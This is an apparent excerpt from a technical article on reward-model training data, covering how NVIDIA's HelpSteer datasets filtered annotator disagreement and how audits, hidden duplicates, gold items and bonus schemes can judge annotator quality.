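Wang and colleagues trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on each dataset and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In each of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, a reward model must give the better of two responses a higher score, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

| Category | Trained on HelpSteer | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
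|---|---|---|
| Chat: good against bad responses | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| Chat-Hard: great against good responses | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 56.8 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning: mathematics and code | 54.9 | 90.7 |
| Overall | 66.1 | 88.8 |
| Prior Sets (excluded from the overall score) | 67.7 | 66.5 |

Quality control may not account for all of the gain of almost 23 points, because nearly everything else about the data also changed. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks with long documents attached, and they averaged 2,491 characters. HelpSteer2's prompts averaged 713 characters, and over 95% of them came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. One language model wrote HelpSteer's responses, while HelpSteer2's came from several generations of NVIDIA models, an outside model and human writers. HelpSteer2's responses were three times as long on average. Each had at least three ratings instead of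 one, and annotators now scored both responses to a prompt in sequence, which the researchers believed made the scores more consistent.

Safety and Reasoning account for about four fifths of the gain, although the dataset was not designed for either. More varied responses could explain this just as well as cleaner labels. The researchers also searched for the weights that best combined the five attributes into a single score for RewardBench, so the benchmark was not entirely independent of the model it tested.

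The last row of the table, Prior Sets, consists of test data from older preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and OpenAI's summaries. The newer reward model did no better there. Wang and colleagues left this category out of the overall score, arguing that it favours models trained on the same datasets and probably contains many labelling errors. Those are fair reasons to distrust the absolute scores, but random errors would only shrink a real difference between two models. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, a gap of 23 points would shrink to about 11. The improvement probably does not extend to this kind of comparison, whether because of the subject matter or because these labels reflect more varied tastes.

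### Selection alone in HelpSteer2-Preference

The next dataset separates selection from everything else. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published direct comparisons of the same kind of response pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale without a midpoint:

- −3, −2 or −1: the first response is much better, better or slightly better
- 1, 2 or 3: the second response is slightly better, better or much better

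Annotators could also declare both responses invalid, and the researchers excluded those answers.

Kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than 2 points. A pair with labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be dropped because its closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. This step removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. The researchers then averaged the three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped every pair that came out at 0, such as one with labels of −1, −1 and 1. That removed 22% of the remaining pairs and raised kappa to 0.878, without any annotator changing a judgement.

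Together, the two rules remove every pair on which the three remaining labels favour different responses. Labels on opposite sides of 0 can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any mix of those averages to 0 after rounding. In the final 7,118 pairs, the three labels can therefore differ only on how much better the preferred response is, which is why kappa is below 1.

Applying the same rules to people who choose at random shows what a kappa of 0.878 is worth. Weighted kappa can be written as:

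kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose three annotators pick any of the six options with equal probability. A pair survives only if all three land on the same side, which happens a quarter of the time. Among the survivors, two annotators' labels are an average of 4/3 apart when squared. Two labels drawn from the surviving data without regard to the pair are 28/3 apart. Kappa is 1 − (4/3) / (28/3) = 0.86. (It is 0.77 if the jump from −1 to 1 counts as one step instead of two, as some software assumes.)

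Random clicking would thus produce a kappa close to the published one after filtering. The real annotators clearly did better than random, since their kappa before filtering was 0.489, compared with 0 for random annotators, and about 70% of their pairs survived filtering, compared with 25%. A dataset paper that reports only the final kappa leaves out the numbers that show this difference.

### What the filter did for the reward model

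Wang and colleagues also tested part of the HelpSteer2-Preference filter by undoing it. They trained Llama 3.1 70B reward models on three versions of the data and searched for training settings the same way each time.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Closest three labels, widely split pairs removed | 93.7 |
| Closest three labels, widely split pairs put back | 92.7 |
| All labels, widely split pairs put back | 92.3 |

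Filtering was therefore associated with a gain of 1.4 points. The comparison is a suitable test because the prompts, responses and annotators were the same throughout. It is also better evidence than the remark by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI that removing weak labels had generally lowered their reward model's accuracy, since they gave no figures. The two results need not conflict, because OpenAI mostly had one label per pair and removed those that looked weak, whereas NVIDIA could see where several people disagreed.

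Another result suggests that the widely split pairs did some harm. All three models started from a reward model that the team had already trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, and that starting model scored 93.0. Training on the filtered preferences raised the score, while training on either less filtered version lowered it.

But the differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance. After submitting the paper, the researchers learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. When they removed those prompts and retrained, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a change as large as the one from discarding the outlying labels. For each model, they also reported whichever saved version did best on RewardBench, which makes a gap of a few tenths of a point even less reliable. The 1-point effect of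 removing widely split pairs is more credible than the 0.4-point effect of trimming labels, though one run of each is weak evidence for either.

Flaws in the benchmark, RewardBench, could affect the result. In a later paper, NVIDIA researchers warned that its correct mathematics answers often had a different format from incorrect ones. Mathematics belongs to the Reasoning category, where removing pairs on which annotators widely disagreed brought the largest gain, from 94.6 to 96.7.

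The last step of the filter, which dropped pairs with an average of 0, was not part of the test. Under the team's best training formula, it could hardly have mattered. That formula multiplies the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty by the strength of the preference:

penalty = −strength × ln P(the chosen response wins)

If the reward model gives the preferred necklace answer a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when annotators call it slightly better and 0.94 when they call it much better. When the overall strength is 0, the penalty is 0 whatever the scores are, so the pair has no effect on training even if it stays in the data. Dropping these pairs raised kappa from 0.843 to 0.878 and changed almost nothing about what the reward model learned.

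Changing the penalty formula raised the score about as much as filtering did. On the same filtered labels, the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty scored 92.7, Meta's method of requiring a wider margin for strong preferences scored 93.0, and multiplying the penalty by preference strength scored 93.7. For a team whose annotators have already marked preference strength, using those marks is a cheaper improvement than paying for extra annotators and discarding the labels of those who disagree.

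### A shared leaning in HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied much the same filter to a dataset of 40,476 pairs. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, including people with science degrees, software engineers and speakers of 13 languages other than English. The paper reports a kappa of 0.890 after filtering, but no kappa for the raw labels and no test of the filter. The authors credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but without a kappa for the raw labels, there is no way to tell how much the filter contributed.

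They trained a separate reward model on each part of the data. The table shows the kappa of each part and its model's accuracy on two benchmarks. RM-Bench includes hard cases in which the worse response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise correct answers.

| Part of the data | Kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.897 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
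| General | 0.896 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.894 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

On RM-Bench, the ranking of the four parts is the exact reverse of their ranking by kappa. This doesn't prove that agreement does harm, because the parts differ in size and subject, three of the kappas are nearly equal, and the code data came first on JudgeBench. But kappa was a poor guide to which data would train the best reward model.

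Length explains much of the RM-Bench result. Preferred responses were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual data and 9% to 19% longer in the other parts, with the largest gap in code. Wang and colleagues compared the multilingual reward model with one trained on the three other parts together, which they call the English model. When both responses were short, each model chose the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong response was long and the right one short, accuracy fell to 78.3% for the multilingual model and 59.8% for the English model.

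The filter could not have removed this leaning, because annotators who share it stay within every limit on disagreement. The guidelines had even told annotators to choose the shorter response when two seemed equal.

NVIDIA also used both reward models to train assistants. Training with the English one raised the average answer length on a set of test conversations from 1,828 characters to 6,920, while training with the multilingual one left it almost unchanged at 1,830. It is debatable whether the added length is harmful. The assistant with the long answers scored 87.0 on a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 69.8 for the other, but an AI judge assigned the scores, and AI judges can also favor long answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that long explanations may suit beginners, who may have been common among the general annotators.

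Kappa also depended on how strongly people stated their preferences. Scale AI's annotators, who labeled the other three parts, often called a response "better", while the multilingual annotators, who worked through a vendor called Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have taught its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger ratings. Stronger ratings spread labels over more of the scale, which increases the gap expected by chance and so raises weighted kappa. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the typical squared gap between annotators was about 0.9 in both the general and the multilingual data. If so, the difference in their kappas would come almost entirely from how much of the scale people used.

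### Whether to drop contested pairs

The argument for filtering is that a reward model can learn little from a contested pair. If 55% of annotators would prefer the long necklace answer, the score difference under the Bradley-Terry formula should be only 0.2, compared with 2.9 if 95% would prefer it. A single label records which answer won but not by how much, and in the 55% case it records the less popular answer as the winner 45% of the time. A large model may memorise such labels, and the NVIDIA team found that its reward models began to overfit after more than one pass through the HelpSteer2-Preference data. Removing these pairs loses little information and may stop some labels from misleading the model, which is consistent with the team's 1.4-point gain.

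This argument treats disagreement as noise, but Zhang and colleagues' reading of divided pairs suggests that much of it comes from taste, unclear prompts or mistakes in a response that only some annotators catch. A filter that keeps the closest labels can discard the label of an annotator who caught such a mistake. Suppose the second response contains a factual error. One annotator notices it and marks −3, while three others miss it and mark 1, 2 and 2. The filter discards the −3, and the pair enters training with close agreement on the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wide disagreement may mean annotators missed something important, but for HelpSteer3-Preference they dropped such pairs rather than have someone look at them again.

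When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, dropping the pair hides that difference. Reducing a three-to-two split to one winner loses the same information, which may be why the standard reward models in Zhang and colleagues' tests were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. But dropping contested pairs also leaves a model no examples from which to learn to keep their scores close. A developer could instead keep the split and train the model to give the more popular response a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4.

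Whether to filter out comparisons on which annotators disagree depends on what the assistant is for. If a developer wants it to get clear cases right, a limit on disagreement is defensible and has some evidence behind it. If it should also serve people who want short answers when most annotators prefer long ones, the filter removes the relevant data. The same trade-off arises when developers use a program, rather than annotators' disagreement, to identify suspect labels.

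### When the test set goes through the same filter

Developers often filter a dataset before setting aside the test pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for instance, the 352 validation pairs passed through the same filter as the 6,766 training pairs. The same reward model can score higher on test pairs filtered this way than on unfiltered ones.

A reward model that matches the annotators on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of contested ones would score 79.5% on a test set of 70 clear pairs and 30 contested ones (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 55%). If the developer drops the contested pairs, the same model scores 90%. A team that compared its old model on the original test set with its new model on the filtered one would see a gain of more than ten points, even if the two models were identical.

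RewardBench avoids this problem because its pairs come from outside the dataset and stay the same for every model. But its designers chose pairs with a definite winner, such as a correct and an incorrect solution. It can show whether filtering improves a model on clear cases, but it contains little that would show whether filtering makes the model worse on contested ones.

A fair test of filtering needs a random, unfiltered sample of pairs with every annotator's label kept. The developer would run reward models trained on filtered and unfiltered data on the same sample and report results for clear and contested pairs separately. For contested pairs, where no single answer is right, the developer would check how well each model's predicted probability matches the split among annotators. None of the three HelpSteer papers reports such a test.

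## How many hidden tests and audits it takes to judge one annotator

The HelpSteer filters removed pairs, but a vendor can also remove annotators, which requires better evidence about each person than agreement with colleagues. Spot audits, hidden duplicates and gold items test an annotator more directly. These tests are noisy because a careful annotator fails some of them and someone who guesses between two responses passes about half. Telling the two apart can take far more than ten gold items, the number after which Potato's example set-up flags people.

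### The careful-or-guessing model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator by a single number, η (eta), the probability that the annotator judges a given pair carefully. Otherwise, the annotator picks one of the two responses at random.

Careful annotators can still differ. If 60% of people would prefer the short necklace answer, a careful annotator in the model has a 60% chance of choosing it. When a pair has one clearly correct answer, a careful annotator always chooses it, so errors come only from guessing. An annotator guesses with probability 1 − η and half of those guesses are wrong, so the noise rate on such pairs is (1 − η) / 2, which is 2.5% for η = 0.95 and 10% for η = 0.80.

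In a spot audit, an expert labels the same pair and the vendor checks whether the two labels match. Suppose a careful annotator prefers the first response with probability p, and the expert prefers it with probability q. They match if both choose the first or both choose the second:

P(match, if careful) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 + c) / 2, where c = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

A guess matches the expert half the time. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η, and averaging c over all the pairs, gives

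P(pass a spot audit) = (1 + cη) / 2

The value of c measures how clear-cut the pairs are to both people. If 90% of careful annotators and 90% of experts would prefer the same response, c is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If only 60% of each group would, c is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the audit is almost no help in telling whether the annotator was paying attention. On OpenAI's summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which puts c at about 0.46 if they were always careful.

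A hidden duplicate replaces the expert with the annotator's own earlier answer. Careful people sometimes change their minds, so the model includes δ (delta), the inconsistency of a careful annotator, who repeats the earlier answer with probability 1 − δ/2. At δ = 0.1, that is 95% of the time. Someone who guesses repeats it half the time, so

P(pass a hidden duplicate) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

If a gold item's answer is certain, a careful annotator always gets it right, and the chance of passing is (1 + η) / 2.

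### How many tests separate two annotators

Suppose a vendor wants to keep annotators with η = 0.95 and dismiss those with η = 0.80, and will accept a 5% risk of error in each case. The share of tests an annotator passes varies by luck around its expected value, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) after n tests. The pass mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each expected value, which gives

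n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the chance that the careless annotator passes one test, and p₁ is the chance that the good annotator does. For hidden duplicates with δ = 0.1, p₀ is 0.86 and p₁ is 0.9275. The formula gives [1.645 × (0.347 + 0.259) / 0.0675]², or about 220 duplicates.

| Test | Careless annotator passes | Good annotator passes | Tests needed |
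|---|---|---|---|
| Spot audit, c = 0.3 | 62.0% | 64.3% | about 5,000 |
| Spot audit, c = 0.46 | 68.4% | 71.9% | about 1,900 |
| Spot audit, c = 0.8 | 82.0% | 88.0% | about 380 |
| Hidden duplicate, δ = 0.1 | 86.0% | 92.8% | about 220 |
| Gold item with a certain answer | 90.0% | 97.5% | about 100 |

The number of tests needed depends mostly on the gap between the two pass rates, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests. Audits do badly on close pairs because even a perfectly careful annotator often disagrees with the expert. At c = 0.3, such an annotator would match the expert only 65% of the time.

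An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, one in twenty of them gold items, would need two weeks to answer 100 gold items. If one pair in ten were a duplicate, 220 duplicates would take a little over two weeks. At c = 0.3, an expert would have to audit every label the annotator produced over five weeks.

The number of duplicates needed depends on how the model treats lapses in attention. Liu and colleagues assume the annotator is either careful on both showings of a pair or guessing on both. If attention instead lapses independently on each showing, a match is informative only when the annotator is careful both times, so η in the formula becomes η². This widens the gap between the good and the careless annotator, and about 95 duplicates would be enough.

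### The published bounds

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well any audit could possibly do on four preference datasets. They imagined an inspector who knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response and makes the best possible use of that knowledge. For such an inspector, the two error rates added together can't fall below

½ × e^(−n × D)

where D measures how differently the good and the careless annotator label a typical pair. When most pairs are close calls, D is small and the bound falls slowly.

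The researchers took the preference shares from existing scores or from reward models, which they adjusted so that a predicted 70% came true about 70% of the time. On three of the datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, the first HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), 100 to 500 labels were needed to bring the combined error down to a level they considered reasonable. The fourth, a curated collection from Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

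These numbers are much lower than 5,000 for two main reasons. First, the researchers compared careless annotators with perfect ones (η = 1), who are easier to tell apart than annotators at 0.80 and 0.95. At c = 0.3, that change cuts the number of audits from about 5,000 to about 2,800. Second, their inspector knows which response most people prefer, whereas a real expert contributes one opinion. If every pair had the same preference share, that knowledge would cut the number further, to about 700. Checking annotators against the settled majority of many experts would therefore take fewer pairs, but each pair would cost more.

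Even a few hundred audits per annotator per week is too many for most projects. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that could pay experts to check that many labels could hire them to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

They conclude that duplicates are the better test whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. This condition seems likely to hold if careful people nearly always give the same answer when they see an item again. In their main pay simulations they set δ to 0.02, and they tried values up to 0.20.

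### How often people repeat their own answers

The few available measurements suggest a much larger δ. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They chose the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to train and test their reward model.

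If these people had η = 0.95, a repeat rate of 68% would imply a δ of about 0.6. The number of duplicates needed to separate the good annotator from the careless one would then rise from 220 to about 2,600, which is fewer than the 5,000 audits but still a lot. The estimate is rough because there were only 75 repeats and the scale allowed ties, so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none.

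If the difference between strong and slight preferences holds up in a larger sample, it also weakens an argument for duplicates. Liu and colleagues say the test avoids the problem of close pairs because its power depends only on δ. But if people contradict themselves more often on close pairs, δ rises on the same pairs where c falls.

A repeat rate also can't show on its own why someone was inconsistent. The formula contains only the product (1 − δ)η, so 68% fits both a careful annotator with changeable views (η = 0.95, δ = 0.6) and a steady one who guesses on most pairs (η = 0.40, δ = 0.1). To interpret the score, a vendor needs a baseline from people who worked on the same kind of pairs and whom it has other reasons to trust. Audits have the same problem with c.

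Comparing annotators with one another avoids the need for a baseline, but chance still affects the results. In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, each of the 16 annotators repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their own labels, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points across annotators. With 200 items each, equally consistent annotators would still show a standard deviation of about 3.1 points by chance. Roughly half of the variance between annotators could therefore be chance, so a vendor that dismissed the least consistent quarter would be choosing partly at random.

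The time between showings also affects how consistent an annotator appears. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. If the vendor repeats a pair too soon, the annotator may remember the earlier answer and give it again, even if it was a guess. If the vendor waits weeks, the test also picks up changes of mind. There is little evidence on the best interval. In a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, the team found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves, and many of those had repeated the items within a single session.

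Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), expert annotators marked errors in descriptions of video clips and later marked 90 of the descriptions again. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for awkward English phrasing but only 0.19 for a missing name, which seems easier to spot.

Some items give annotators no reason to prefer one rating over another, so even careful annotators can rate them inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at ratings from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models. One person had rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange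 differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 involved content that offered no basis for a stable preference. A vendor that picks duplicates at random will include items like these, and they will count against careful annotators as much as careless ones.

### What each test misses

The model assumes that an annotator who isn't careful flips a coin. But annotators who want to save effort can follow a rule instead, such as choosing the longer response. Someone who always does this passes every duplicate, while a careful annotator with δ = 0.1 fails one in twenty.

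An annotator who always clicks the same side also passes every duplicate if the responses appear in the same order both times. Swapping the sides exposes this, because the annotator then contradicts the earlier choice on every pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used this design with at least 12 items between the two showings, and annotators gave exactly the same similarity rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the question. Swapping does not catch a preference for longer responses, because the annotator still picks the same response after the swap.

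| Annotator's habit | Spot audits | Duplicates, same order | Duplicates, sides swapped | Easy gold items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on some pairs | Detect it slowly | Detect it | Detect it | Detect it |
| Always picks the longer response | Detect it slowly | Miss it | Miss it | Detect it only if the shorter response is sometimes correct |
| Always clicks left | Detect it | Miss it | Detect it at once | Detect it |
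| Judges carefully but has unusual tastes | May fail a good annotator | Pass the annotator | Pass the annotator | Pass the annotator |
| Cannot judge difficult pairs | Detect it slowly | Sometimes detect it | Sometimes detect it | Miss it |

Audits can in principle detect an annotator who always picks the longer response, because experts will sometimes prefer the shorter one. If experts choose the longer response on 60% of pairs, this annotator matches them 60% of the time, while a fully careful annotator at c = 0.3 matches them 65% of the time. Telling the two apart would take about 1,000 audits.

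Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a consistency test that doesn't repeat any pair, so remembering an earlier answer is less of a problem. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. The test is weak against guessing. Three coin flips can come out in eight ways and only two of them form a contradiction, so someone who guesses passes 75% of the time. An annotator who always chooses the longer response always passes. A project that has annotators rank all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can't use the test, because a ranking rules out contradictions.

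Other annotators are consistent but answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Either could repeat every answer perfectly, so finding the difference requires comparing how groups of annotators respond to particular items, or asking people how they understood the instructions.

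Easy gold items have a different weakness, which shows up if carelessness makes people less sensitive to quality instead of making them guess. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, include a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that works this way:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ × (score of A − score of B)))

A fully careful annotator has θ = 1, and an annotator with θ = 0.5 notices differences half as well. On a very clear gold item, with a score difference of 6, the second annotator is right 95% of the time, about as often as someone who guesses on one pair in ten. On an ordinary pair with a difference of 1, this annotator chooses the better response 62% of the time, compared with 73% for a fully careful annotator. Under the careful-or-guessing model, an annotator would have to guess on almost half of such pairs to do that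 badly. The gold score would therefore greatly overstate the quality of this annotator's labels on close pairs.

Harder gold items might measure that skill, but their answers are less certain, which makes them more like audits. The developer has to choose between a test that can be scored reliably and one that resembles the difficult part of the work.

### Dismissing people after a short test

Under Potato's 70% pass mark, an annotator who guesses every time has a 17% chance of passing by getting at least seven of the ten gold items right, while an annotator with η = 0.80 passes 99% of the time. The rule therefore catches most people who aren't reading at all but almost nobody else.

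A stricter pass mark catches more careless annotators but also dismisses more good ones. The table shows the chance of dismissal at pass marks of 70% and 90%. In its third row, the gold items are debatable, so a good annotator matches the answer key only 80% of the time.

| Annotator | Below 7 of 10 | Below 14 of 20 | Below 9 of 10 | Below 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (η = 0.95), clear gold items | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
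| Careless (η = 0.80), clear gold items | 1.3% | 0.2% | 26% | 32% |
| Good, debatable gold items | 12% | 9% | 62% | 79% |
| Guesses every time | 83% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the gold items are clear, lengthening the test from 10 to 20 items with a 90% pass mark makes it slightly less likely to fail good annotators or pass bad ones. If the items are debatable, good annotators have an expected score of 80%, so a longer test makes them more likely to fail. Before setting a pass mark, a vendor should find out how trusted annotators score on the same items.

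A small risk of dismissing a good annotator also adds up across many annotators and repeated tests. Suppose a vendor has 80 good and 20 careless annotators and requires each to answer at least nine of ten clear items correctly. One round dismisses about two good annotators and five careless ones, so more than a quarter of those dismissed were good. If the vendor repeats the test with new items every week and judges each week separately, a good annotator has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 20 weeks.

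The first round also lowers the average noise rate on clear pairs only from 4.0% to about 3.7%, because most of the careless annotators pass. Removing the few people who guess on everything would reduce noise much more per dismissal, and even a short test is enough to identify them.

Dismissing inconsistent annotators can also shift the labels in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Whatever the cause, a filter that looks neutral would have made the dataset stricter. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.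 The researchers leave open whether the filter would have improved a reward model.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A test of fixed length wastes effort on annotators whose quality is obvious early. To avoid this, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, use acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The inspector decides only whether to accept a batch of labels, without estimating its error rate. Buyers set an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risks they will tolerate of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. These determine how many labels to inspect and how many errors to allow.

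In double sampling, the inspector starts with a small sample, accepts the work if it has very few errors, and rejects it if it has many. The inspector draws a second sample only if the result falls in between. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling could cut the number of inspected labels by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees.

Estimating an error rate precisely takes a large sample. If an inspector finds 2 errors in 20 labels from a large batch, the 95% confidence interval for the batch's error rate runs from about 1% to 32%. This calculation assumes that the inspector can tell for certain whether a label is wrong. That assumption fits factual tasks and clear gold items better than close preference pairs, where the inspector may just have different taste from the annotator.

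Sequential testing reconsiders the decision after every answer. In the example with clear gold items, the careless annotator gets 10% wrong and the good one 2.5%, so the careless one is four times as likely to give a wrong answer and 0.90 / 0.975, or 0.92, times as likely to give a right one. The vendor keeps a running product, multiplying by 4 for each wrong answer and by 0.92 for each right one. For a 5% risk of error either way, it dismisses the annotator when the product reaches 19 and clears the annotator when it falls to 1/19.

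Under this rule, 37 right answers in a row clear an annotator, and three wrong answers in the first 18 items lead to dismissal. One mistake cancels about 17 right answers. On average the test needs about 60 gold items for a good annotator and 40 to 50 for a careless one, compared with 100 for the fixed test. The limits allow for checking after every answer, so the risk doesn't grow as it would with a separate test each week. But people get tired or change their habits, so the vendor has to start a new count periodically, and each new count adds a 5% risk.

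Even with sequential testing, a weak test needs a lot of labels. For audits at c = 0.3, sequential testing would lower the average from about 5,000 labels to about 2,400, which is still more than two weeks of an annotator's entire output. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) adapts the same kind of test so that a project can choose which worker to ask next as well as when to stop.

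### Paying for test results

A vendor can use test scores to set pay rather than to decide whom to dismiss. Liu and colleagues analyse this as a contract between a company that wants good labels and an annotator who finds careful work tiring. The company announces how it will pay, the annotator decides how careful to be, and the company sees only the test results. They compare this with an ideal case in which the company can observe η directly and pay for exactly the effort it wants.

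The simplest contract is a pass-or-fail bonus. Suppose an annotator earns it by getting at least 95 of 100 clear gold items right:

| η | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 96% |
| 0.98 | 99.9% |

An annotator who relaxes from η = 0.98 to 0.95 reduces their chance of a bonus by only about 4 percentage points, but relaxing further to 0.90 reduces it by another 34. The annotator therefore eases off until the effort saved is no longer worth the added risk, and settles a little above the level at which the average score equals the pass mark, here η = 0.90. With more test items, luck affects the score less, so the annotator can settle closer to that level.

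The company can adjust the pass mark to get the effort it wants, but the annotator will still sometimes fail through bad luck and lose the whole bonus. The theory assumes that people dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. That extra pay accounts for most of the gap between the pass-or-fail contract and the ideal.

A linear bonus pays a small amount for each test passed. Improving from 0.95 to 0.98 earns as much as improving from 0.80 to 0.83, so annotators have no threshold to drift towards. One unlucky answer costs them little, and over many tests good and bad luck largely cancel out. With n tests, the gap to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n for linear bonuses but only to 1/√(n log n) for pass-or-fail ones. Going from 100 to 400 tests would cut the linear gap to 25% of its size and the pass-or-fail gap to about 44%. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract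 can improve on the 1/n rate.

The advantage depends on how annotators behave. If they cared only about their average pay, a linear bonus could reach the ideal with a single test. If they could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, pass-or-fail bonuses would be better, as earlier work in economics had shown. Liu and colleagues argue that effort varies continuously, which seems more realistic. The follow-up paper on gold items extends the pass-or-fail result to other kinds of tests and tries the approach with paid annotators recruited through Prolific.

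Both contracts reward whatever the test measures. The theory assumes that an annotator can only be more careful or guess more often, so a higher score always means more care. In practice, an annotator who always chooses the longer response can earn the full bonus for consistent duplicates with almost no reading, while a careful annotator loses some of it for every honest change of mind. At the 68% repeat rate measured for real response pairs, the careful annotator's bonus would be about a third smaller. A bonus based on gold items avoids this problem only if the correct response is often the shorter one.

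## Experiments with gold items, attention checks and bonuses

Bonuses and dismissals based on gold items are only as fair as the answer key, and most preference pairs have no certain answer. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues reprint a HelpSteer pair in which a user asks about the history of the bed. Both responses trace its development from simple platforms through medieval canopies to the adjustable bed. If a vendor used this pair as a gold item, careful annotators would pass or fail according to their taste.

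### Finding pairs with a certain answer

Liu and colleagues set two criteria for a gold item. Its correct answer must be certain, because a considered choice on a 50/50 pair can't be distinguished from a guess. It should also look like the other items, so that annotators treat it no differently.

To find such pairs, they run an existing reward model over the data and rank the pairs by how far its prediction lies from a coin flip:

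certainty = |P(A beats B) − 0.5|

A pair with a predicted probability of 97% has a certainty of 0.47, and a pair with 55% has a certainty of 0.05. The developer keeps the highest-ranked pairs, and experts then remove any that look doubtful.

It is hard to do without the expert check. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the most confident tenth of a Skywork reward model's predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. That is good for a ranking, but an answer key needs to be more accurate. If the key is wrong on 8% of gold items, an annotator who never makes a mistake still has a 19% chance of scoring below nine on a set of ten. Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the original annotators, but only a person reading the pair can tell which.

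The two criteria also conflict, since ordinary work contains many pairs that are closer than those at the top of the ranking. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues used pairs with a predicted probability above 0.9999, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a score difference of at least 9.2. As with any easy gold item, passing is weak evidence of an annotator's skill on close pairs.

This selection method can also reinforce the reward model's biases. If the existing model overrates long responses, the longer response will win in most of the pairs at the top of its ranking. Annotators who also favor long responses will pass more easily, and their labels will train the next reward model. Experts can remove a pair whose gold label is wrong, but they never see the pairs in which a short response was clearly better and the model gave both responses similar scores.

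Developers can use human agreement instead of a reward model to choose test questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, took four test questions from items on which people had agreed very highly in an earlier round. Questions chosen this way may reflect the earlier annotators' biases instead of the reward model's, which may be no better.

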